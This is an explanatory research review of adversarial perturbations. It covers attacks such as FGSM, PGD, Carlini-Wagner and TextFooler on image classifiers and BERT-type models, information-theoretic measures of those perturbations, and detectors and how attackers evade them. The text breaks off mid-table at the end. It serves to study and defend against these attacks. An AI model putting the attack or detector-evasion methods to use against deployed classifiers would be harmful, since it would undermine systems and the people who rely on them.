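# How much information adversarial perturbations carry, and whether they exploit non-robust features

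## Adversarial perturbations and what "information" can mean

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, starts with a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network labels the altered picture, called an adversarial example, as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and found one very close to every image they tried.

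Researchers have since disagreed about how much information a perturbation adds to an input, and about whether it works by altering patterns that really do predict the label. They disagree about the amount partly because they use "information" in at least three senses.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers (one per pixel for a grey image, three per pixel for a colour one) and returns a probability for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Most of the evidence comes from three image collections: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

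### Budgets and attacks

Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed under the chosen norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

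Whether a perturbation counts as small can depend heavily on whether its size is measured by the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only three values from one end of the scale to the other gives almost the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ norm about 32 times as large. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

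An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

The evidence relies on four attacks, all of which use the gradient, meaning the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest as the pixels change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

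$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, brings the result back within the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, starting from a random point near the image. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

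DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear near the current point, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on average. The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack is targeted, and minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the target class outscores all the others. Carlini and Wagner then round the result to whole pixel values, because their changes are so small that rounding can undo them. Most earlier work had skipped this step. In one extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

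The choice of attack therefore determines much of how the perturbed images look. FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, even when a smaller change would fool the model. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

In all four attacks, the damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. They call this "accidental steganography", because a faint signal that lines up with the weights affects the output more than much larger signals that don't. Random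 noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial perturbation, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Deep networks also tolerate random noise better. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

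### Transfer

A perturbation transfers if it was made against one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on MNIST with two networks that differed in the width of their hidden layers (100 units and 200). Examples built against the wider network made the narrower one err on 20.3% of images, and examples built against the narrower network made the wider one err on 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Many examples also transferred to networks trained on a separate half of the data, which is harder to explain as an accident of one training run.

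How well perturbations transfer between two models depends on how the models were trained. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, or training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. It scored 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% against seven-step PGD aimed at the network itself. Its accuracy was 64.2% on perturbations made against a second copy, trained the same way but independently. Perturbations made against a copy trained only on unmodified images hardly transferred, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

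### Three quantities measured in bits

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe a random quantity. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A roll of a fair die has entropy $\log_2 6$, about 2.58 bits. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. If X is the die roll and Y is whether the roll is even, X determines Y and the mutual information is 1 bit. A minimal sufficient statistic is the lowest-entropy summary of an input that keeps all its information about the label. If the label is Y, that summary is "odd" or "even", which has 1 bit of entropy. The other 1.58 bits in the roll are irrelevant to the label.

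Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so a single image has an entropy only once a distribution is specified. "Information" can therefore mean different things in different studies. One meaning is the number of bits needed to describe the perturbed input. Another is the number of irrelevant bits kept in the model's internal representation. *One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) defines this quantity as the entropy of the features the model extracts minus the entropy of the minimal sufficient statistic, and calls it redundancy, although the irrelevant bits need not repeat anything. A third meaning is the number of bits the perturbation carries about a label, either the true one or the attacker's target.

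A toy task from Fawzi and colleagues is small enough that all three can be counted. The images are 5 by 5 pixels. Five contain one vertical line, each in a different column, and five contain one horizontal line. Every pixel is also shifted by a tiny amount a, brighter in the vertical-line images and darker in the horizontal-line ones. The label is the orientation of the line, so the faint shift in brightness predicts it as reliably as the line does. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets all ten images right without using the line's orientation. Subtracting 2a from every pixel of a vertical-line image makes that classifier label it horizontal, while a person still sees the same vertical line.

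If the ten images in this example are equally likely, describing one takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, of which 1 is for the label and 2.32 are for the position of the line, which is irrelevant. If the attacker shifts every image toward the other class, there are still ten distinct images, so the attack adds no bits. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each image to decide whether to shift it, there are twenty equally likely images and the description takes 4.32 bits. The classifier's brightness score takes only two values on the clean images, one per class, so it keeps no irrelevant bits about them. The sign of the shift carries 1 bit about a label, since it indicates the class the attacker is pushing toward. The count is therefore 0 or 1 depending on the question, although the attack, the classifier and the mistake are the same throughout.

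### How much a budget can hold

The same bookkeeping for a real image gives more lopsided numbers. What follows is a calculation, not a measurement. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by anything from −8 to +8, which is 17 levels. The budget therefore has room for

$$3{,}072 \times \log_2 17 \approx 12{,}560 \text{ bits}$$

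ignoring the values so near 0 or 255 that they cannot move the full distance. The raw image takes 24,576 bits, so a change that most people would overlook has room for about half as many bits as the picture itself. FGSM uses only the two extreme levels, which caps it at 3,072 bits. Even the lowest-order-bit attack on Inception v3, whose inputs have 299 × 299 × 3 values, had room for some 268,000.

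A targeted attacker needs to specify only one of the nine wrong classes for a CIFAR-10 image, which takes $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, if all nine are equally likely. The perturbation budget allows about four thousand times as much information.

The 12,560 bits are a ceiling, though, and how much of it a perturbation really fills depends on what the person receiving it already knows. Suppose a colleague has the original image, the trained model and the attack program, and the program is deterministic. Once the colleague learns the target class, they can run the program and get the identical perturbation, value for value. To them the perturbation adds no further uncertainty:

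$$H(\delta \mid x, \theta, t) = 0$$

where δ is the perturbation, x the image, θ the model's weights and t the target. If they lack only the target, the perturbation can tell them at most 3.17 bits. If they lack the model, it may tell them a great deal more, most of it about the model: an FGSM perturbation is just a list of the signs of that model's gradient at that image.

PGD is deterministic once its starting point is fixed, but different random starts can produce very different perturbations for the same image. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times from random points around each image, up to 100,000 times for some images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Someone who does not know the starting point would therefore need many extra bits to identify the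 perturbation, although those bits make almost no difference to how well the attack works.

A general-purpose compression program has neither the original image nor the model. A perturbed image can therefore take up noticeably more space on disk, even though the perturbation adds zero bits for someone who already has the model, the original image and the target. A claim that perturbations carry "a lot" or "very little" information is hard to assess until its author states what the receiver already has.

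### Three rival accounts

Counting bits leaves open what the bits are about, and on that there are three accounts.

Wang and colleagues propose an irrelevant-bits account, in which a classifier works by erasing whatever is irrelevant to the label, and an attack succeeds by adding irrelevant input that the model never learned to erase. They also give a theorem meant to show that such bits are necessary.

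*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an attack succeeds by altering non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label across the whole data distribution but that a small change can reverse. The faint brightness in the line images is a similar pattern.

On the model-specific-bugs account, an attack exploits a flaw of one trained model and alters no predictive pattern in the data.

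Wang and colleagues expect perturbations to transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn to erase the same bits, while Ilyas and colleagues expect transfer because such models learn the same fragile patterns. A flaw peculiar to one model gives no reason to expect transfer, so the bugs account fits best where perturbations don't transfer. Each of the three accounts could also be true of different perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues allow for this. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no non-robust features, and they claim only that non-robust features are one real source of the problem.

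## Measuring perturbed images: entropy, compressed size and memorisation cost

Wang and colleagues tested their irrelevant-bits account by measuring images directly. If an attack works by adding bits that the classifier never learned to erase, perturbed images should be more complex than the clean originals, and the difference should be detectable without a classifier. They compared clean MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with versions perturbed by FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

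The natural measure for a single image would be its Kolmogorov complexity, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes as the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers instead use entropy estimates and compression programs, which measure the perturbed image without access to the original or the model.

### How the image measurements work

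The simplest estimate is plug-in entropy. Count how often each symbol appears in the image (on MNIST, a symbol could be a grey level), divide by the total number of symbols, and treat the resulting frequencies as if they were the true probabilities:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times symbol i appears and n is the total. The formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so an image with half its pixels black and half white scores 1 bit whether they form a chessboard, two solid blocks or television static.

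Plug-in entropy also tends to be too low, because a small sample misses rare symbols. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, put the shortfall at about (S − 1)/2n when n is large, where n is the number of samples, S is the number of possible symbols and the entropy is in natural-log units (1.44 bits each). Their estimator, which Wang and colleagues label JVHW, adds 1/2n to the plug-in term for each common symbol. For each rare symbol, it replaces −p ln p, which is hard to estimate near zero, with a close polynomial approximation that can be estimated from a sample without bias. With n samples, the method does about as well as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n samples.

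The remaining measurement is file size after JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality settings, the rounding is so severe that the strengths of most faint, fine patterns become zero and take up almost no space. Wang and colleagues set the quality to 20, following earlier work in which this much compression did little harm to classification accuracy. They also report the size of each file before JPEG compression.

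| Images | Plug-in entropy (bits) | JVHW entropy (bits) | Original file (bytes) | JPEG, quality 20 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 9.595 | 7.104 | 1,845.98 | 741.36 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 9.937 | 7.710 | 2,717.01 | 872.40 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 9.675 | 7.147 | 1,880.41 | 743.02 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 9.621 | 7.113 | 1,850.54 | 741.56 |
| MNIST, clean | 1.741 | 1.887 | 988.89 | 431.40 |
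| MNIST, FGSM | 2.488 | 2.601 | 1,690.36 | 503.54 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 4.844 | 5.088 | 1,654.99 | 510.41 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 4.094 | 4.301 | 1,159.01 | 437.27 |

The perturbed images score higher than the clean ones on every measure, and Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial images are more complex.

### What the increases depend on

On CIFAR-10, compressed size increases by 17.7% for FGSM, but only 0.22% for DeepFool and 0.03% for Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner increase is 0.20 bytes, or 1.6 bits, which is less than the 3.17 bits needed to name one of nine wrong classes. Yet DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are highly effective attacks that change the image no more than they have to. The increase therefore mostly reflects how much unnecessary change an attack makes, and is a poor measure of whether the attack works.

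This is consistent with the irrelevant-bits account, because Wang and colleagues put the theoretical minimum for a successful attack at a single bit. But almost any rise would then fit the account equally well, whether 17.7% or 0.03%, so the table is only weak evidence for it. A stronger test would be to predict how many extra bits it takes to make a given model fail.

JPEG itself is probably part of the reason the increases are tiny. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that recompressing an image often restored much of the accuracy lost to small FGSM perturbations, but was not enough against larger ones. The rounding that removes a faint perturbation from the image also keeps it from adding to the file size. Before the quality-20 step, the increases on CIFAR-10 are larger (47%, 1.9% and 0.25%), but the attacks rank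 in the same order.

On MNIST the entropy increases are much bigger. DeepFool raises plug-in entropy from 1.741 to 4.844 bits. Most of a clean MNIST image is background whose pixels all have the same value, so the image takes few bits to describe, and almost any noise gives the background new pixel values. A CIFAR-10 photograph already contains a wide range of colours, so a little more variation barely raises its entropy.

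DeepFool's perturbations are usually several times smaller than FGSM's, but on MNIST they add more plug-in entropy (3.1 bits against 0.75). This is probably because FGSM moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε, which turns each grey level into at most two new ones and so adds at most 1 bit (ignoring pixels where the gradient is exactly zero). DeepFool moves different pixels by different amounts, which scatters the background over many grey levels. Plug-in entropy is therefore much more sensitive to how varied the changes are than to how large they are.

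The CIFAR-10 entropies may also be close to the maximum the estimate allows, although this is an inference, since Wang and colleagues don't name the symbols they counted. A single colour value between 0 and 255 can have at most 8 bits of entropy, so a figure of 9.595 must come from symbols with more possible values. If each symbol is the full colour of one pixel, a 32-by-32 image has only 1,024 of them, and the plug-in estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 1{,}024$, or 10 bits, which it reaches when no two pixels share a colour. Clean images would then be only 0.405 bits below the maximum, and FGSM's increase would cover 0.342 bits of that gap.

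In that case the sample would also be far too small. Jiao and colleagues proved that in the worst case any reliable estimate needs many more than S/ln S samples, where S is the number of possible colours. Here S is about 16.8 million, so S/ln S is about a million. Real images are more regular than the worst case, but 1,024 pixels is only about a thousandth of that number.

The JVHW figures on CIFAR-10 are also odd. They are more than 2 bits below the plug-in figures, although the correction normally raises the estimate, as it does on MNIST. My best guess is that the two columns count different symbols, perhaps full colours in one and separate colour values in the other.

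### Labels and random noise

The account is about bits that are irrelevant to the label, but none of these measurements uses the labels. Histogram entropy and JPEG size include both relevant and irrelevant bits. In the toy line images, the attacker who tossed a coin added 1 bit of entropy by altering a pattern that predicts the label. Higher entropy is therefore just as compatible with the view that attacks alter non-robust features.

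*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines an attack as a perturbation that reduces the mutual information between input and label as much as possible. Under this definition, every attack transfers between classifiers, because none can recover information that the input has lost. But the definition describes ordinary adversarial images poorly. People can still identify the correct label, so most of the label information must remain.

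The table also lacks a control with random noise of matched size. One such control would replace each sign in an FGSM perturbation with a random one. The new perturbation would be exactly as large and should spread the pixel values about as much, so plug-in entropy would be unlikely to distinguish the two. But the random version, like other random noise, would do far less damage.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to images and find that it also increases complexity and causes errors. With noise at a tenth of the signal strength, a DenseNet, a deep image classifier, had an accuracy of 34.3% on CIFAR-10. They take this as the same phenomenon. However, the noise is large. A CIFAR-10 image with values near the middle of the scale has a Euclidean length of about 28, so noise a tenth as long would measure 2.8, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation that uses the whole 8/255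 budget on every value. These results support the claim that added complexity can come with errors, but they also show that added complexity is not specific to attacks.

### The memorisation test

Wang and colleagues' other test comes closer to their claim, because fitting a network to data does involve labels. They started with an MNIST network that has one hidden layer of 64 units and about 50,800 weights, enough to fit the whole training set. They fixed randomly chosen weights at zero and trained the rest. They used a binary search to find the smallest number of trainable weights that still reached the required training accuracy. Each training run halves the range of possible answers, so the search takes about 16 runs. They repeated it for several levels of allowed error, both with and without the non-linear step between layers.

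Networks always needed fewer weights to fit clean images than perturbed ones. They also fitted clean images in fewer passes through the data, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This is what the irrelevant-bits account predicts, but there is another explanation. Wang and colleagues do not state which labels the perturbed images had. If the images kept their original labels, which is the natural reading, each had been pushed toward one class but was still labelled as another. A network would need extra weights to override the patterns that indicate the wrong class, even if the perturbation had added no irrelevant bits. Shuffling the labels of clean images would also raise the memorisation cost, without changing any pixels. Testing matched random noise would have helped here too, because it adds irrelevant bits without pushing images toward any particular class.

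The weight counts are also upper limits on the number of weights needed, because deleting weights at random is unlikely to find the most compact network that fits the data. The test therefore compares how well this procedure works on the two sets of images, which is only an indirect measure of how many bits they contain.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A different approach is to look at where a perturbed image lies in relation to other images. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured this with a quantity known as LID, which estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a single point. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The dimension m therefore follows from how fast volume grows with radius:

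$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

For a dataset, the number of neighbours within a given distance stands in for volume. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from a point x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a LID of about 1.7, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give about 5.8. A high value means the neighbours are all roughly equally far away. LID is different from density. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points that each have 50 neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same estimated density, but with LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

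They expected adversarial images to have high LIDs because natural images occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image slightly off that surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several parts of the data.

To test this, they took batches of 100 normal images and made two copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. They ran all three versions through the network and computed each one's LID at every layer from its nearest normal images in the batch (20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10). Then they trained a simple classifier on these values to separate the adversarial images from the other two kinds. Unlike the entropy table, this experiment includes a noise control. At the network's last layer, noisy and normal CIFAR-10 images had almost the same LIDs, while adversarial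 images had much higher ones.

The LID detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one, so guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 98.94% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 82.38% against the one-step gradient attack, FGSM. The file-size results showed the opposite pattern, with FGSM standing out and Carlini-Wagner almost undetectable, so LID must be picking up something other than the amount of added noise.

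LID describes how a particular network responds to a perturbation, rather than information in the image. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting the input, and the adversarial images became distinguishable only in the last eight, not at the pixel level. Such a response is compatible with all three accounts of why attacks work.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the signal weakens considerably for adversarial images that the network misclassifies with more confidence, and for images made against a different network. In most cases, their detectors caught fewer than half of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, even after training on the same kind of attack. This may be because a high LID marks closeness to a boundary between classes. An image that has only just crossed the boundary has neighbours on both sides, but one deep inside the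 wrong class may look like an ordinary member of it at the last layer.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

Recent work has also measured the dimension of the whole region that a network assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They collected many such images and computed the participation ratio,

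$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ's are the variances of the collection along its main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the region of images assigned to a single class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a single class had a dimension of about 10. The result was similar for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, where a string of gibberish gave a region about as large as a meaningful description did.

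This could help explain how an attack can succeed while adding almost nothing to a file. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it will contain a point close to almost any image. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's number of dimensions rises from a few to all 3,072.

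The figure of 3,060 depends partly on the method, because the search starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. A second estimate, based on distances between nearest neighbours, gave a lower bound of 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were also harder to attack, so the measure does correlate with robustness. This correlation doesn't show whether reducing the dimension would itself make a network robust.

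### Detecting perturbed images

Wang and colleagues suggest using complexity estimates as a first filter for attacks. Their table compares averages, but a filter has to classify a single image without the clean original. A photograph of gravel takes up far more space than one of a clear sky, and that difference would hide an increase of 0.03%.

Later detectors avoid this problem in several ways. *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) measures entropy in small patches of a map showing which parts of the image the network responds to, and flags images whose average entropy crosses a threshold. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes other detectors that compare an image's entropy before and after reducing the number of values each pixel can take, so that each image serves as its own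 baseline.

Some papers use "entropy" to mean the uncertainty in the network's prediction, which can move in the opposite direction from the entropy of the image. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that networks often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence, which means low prediction entropy. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) sets a lower and an upper limit on prediction entropy and treats any image outside that range as an attack.

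Dimension is similarly ambiguous. Ma and colleagues found that the network's activations have a higher dimension for adversarial images, but *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Shouraki, 2025) found that the gradients an image produces in the network's weights have a lower one. The *GradID* detector caught between 92.7% and 100% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack. However, the procedure computes each gradient using the image's true label, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Given the true label, a misclassified image already stands out by its high loss. The detector also flags anything outside the 10th to 90th percentile of clean images, so it should raise a false alarm on about one clean image in five.

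LID is still in use. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists it among existing methods for detecting adversarial images, and *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies a version of it to text prompts. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it alongside other distance measures on models that combine images and text. They argue that attacks on these models also push images away from the region where clean ones lie.

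Most of these results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of reusing detectors across networks, points out that detectors that look reliable under that assumption often fail once the attacker takes them into account. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested unaware attackers. Ma and colleagues tried an attack that also aimed to keep LID low, and it failed on at least 95.7% of images. But Lu and colleagues note that other researchers got past the same detector within months. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that their method holds up against informed attackers, though independent attempts to break it could still overturn that result.

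An adversarial image can get past a complexity detector and still fool the classifier, so an unusual complexity score is a by-product of particular attacks, and an attack can succeed without one.

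## Measuring perturbed text, and whether text classifiers rely on non-robust features

An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible edit to text changes a whole character, which a reader can see. Attackers therefore try to keep the text's meaning the same, and the perturbation budget limits how many words may change and how far the meaning may drift.

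### How a text attack chooses its words

TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is a common example. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its gradient. To rank the words by importance, it deletes each one in turn and records how far confidence in the correct label falls. It skips function words such as "the" and "when".

TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms for it. It drops any that are a different part of speech, and any that would change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate sentence-comparison model. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack uses the one among them that is closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word.

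Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to tasks such as classification. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, changing 6.1% of the words cut its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

The number of possible swaps puts a ceiling on how much information they can carry. Choosing five words in a 200-word review, with 50 candidates for each, takes

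$$\log_2 \binom{200}{5} + 5\log_2 50 \approx 31.2 + 28.2 \approx 59 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 1/200 of the 12,560 bits that fit in the usual CIFAR-10 budget. TextFooler needed to swap about 13 words per review against BERT, and at that rate the ceiling is about 141 bits. Both figures are too high in practice, because the filters remove many of the candidates. A film review also has only one wrong label, so anyone with the original review, the model and the attack program needs no further bits to reproduce the swaps.

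Longer candidate lists seem to raise attack success only slightly. In *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021), a targeted version of TextFooler succeeded on 34.2% of English texts with 15 candidates per word and 37.2% with 50, although each swap can carry 1.7 more bits with the longer list.

### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) asked crowdworkers to classify original and perturbed texts, and they did about equally well on both. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter test. It showed crowdworkers 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, with the changed word highlighted in context, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did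 best, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

An attack keeps the meaning only if all of its swaps do. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$\hat{p}(\text{valid}) = \sum_i \hat{p}(i)\, v^i$$

where $\hat{p}(i)$ is the share of attacks that change i words and v is the share of acceptable swaps. If v is 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and an attack with three has a 1.4% chance. They concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

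This estimate treats swaps as independent. A swap can also change a review's meaning without changing its label, as when "slow" replaces "dull" in a negative review. But if a swap weakens the wording that human readers use to judge sentiment, the classifier's mistake partly reflects a real loss of evidence, and explaining it would not require irrelevant bits or non-robust features.

### Entropy and compressed size

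Wang and colleagues repeated their complexity measurements on text, using versions of FGSM, DeepFool and FGVM, a close relative of FGSM. They measured only the altered words, comparing each original word with its replacement. These are the results for IMDB:

| Words | Bits per character | Bit-wise entropy | Compressed size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.556 | 0.99775 | 2.235 |
| FGSM | 4.671 | 0.99926 | 3.027 |
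| FGVM | 4.701 | 0.99944 | 3.481 |
| DeepFool | 4.632 | 0.99953 | 3.156 |

On Reuters news text, bits per character rose from 4.946 to between 5.032 and 5.202, and compressed size rose from 1.934 bytes to between 3.181 and 3.301 bytes.

Wang and colleagues also report a byte-wise entropy, but it adds no evidence because it is the bits per character divided by eight, apart from rounding. The bit-wise entropy, which treats the text as a string of zeros and ones, was already so close to its maximum of 1 that it could hardly rise.

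The compressed sizes increase by 35% to 56% on IMDB, far more than for most of the CIFAR-10 attacks. However, the CIFAR-10 figures cover whole images, while the IMDB figures cover only the changed words. In a 200-word review with five swapped words, 97.5% of the words stay the same, so the increase for the whole review would be much smaller.

There is also no control in which random synonyms replace the same words. Common words tend to be short, so a substitute is likely to be rarer and longer than the original. That could raise the compressed size whether or not the swap changes the classifier's prediction.

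### Word frequency

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) ran a similar control in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, but measured word frequency instead of compressed size. They attacked RoBERTa (a later model of the same type as BERT), which scored 93.4% on clean IMDB reviews. The frequencies below are natural logarithms of a word's count in the training set, averaged over the swaps.

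| Attack | Original words | Substitutes | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic search | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

PWWS ranks words by importance and takes synonyms from a dictionary. Its substitutes are about 12 times rarer than the words they replace, while random synonyms are about 67 times rarer and do much less harm. The attacks in the first two rows are especially similar. Both pick words at random and draw on the same lists of synonyms, and their substitutes are almost equally rare. They differ only in which synonym they choose, but one lowers accuracy by 6 points and the other by 52.

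Rarity is therefore mostly a by-product of replacing words with synonyms, and the damage depends on which synonym the attack selects. Random noise and deliberate perturbations differ in the same way on images. A small test in *Evasion Attacks* by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fits this pattern. They added fixed misspellings, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase to spam messages, without optimising them against the filter, and the filter classified none of the messages as legitimate.

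Word rarity can still help detect an attack. Mozes and colleagues replace each uncommon word with its most frequent near-synonym and flag a text if the classifier's confidence is much lower on the reworded version than on the original. The method caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDB while flagging 9.3% of clean reviews. Classifying the reworded texts also raised accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%.

It may not work as well on attacks that choose equally common substitutes. Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks in this way, which made them much weaker. But the restriction also left fewer substitutes to choose from, so the test can't show whether rarity itself contributes to the damage.

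### Surprisal and density

Word frequency ignores context. Surprisal takes it into account by measuring how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A language model supplies each word's probability. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Perplexity, the usual summary for a whole text, is 2 raised to the average surprisal.

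Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared perplexity under the language model GPT-2 with the word-frequency method of Mozes and colleagues and with a new density measure. The density measure takes the 768 numbers that BERT computes just before its final decision, reduces them to 100, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training texts of each class. It treats a text as suspicious if it falls where the distribution has low density. Each score below is a probability of correct ranking, as for the LID detector on images, so guessing gives 50%.

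| Measure | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BAE | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE |
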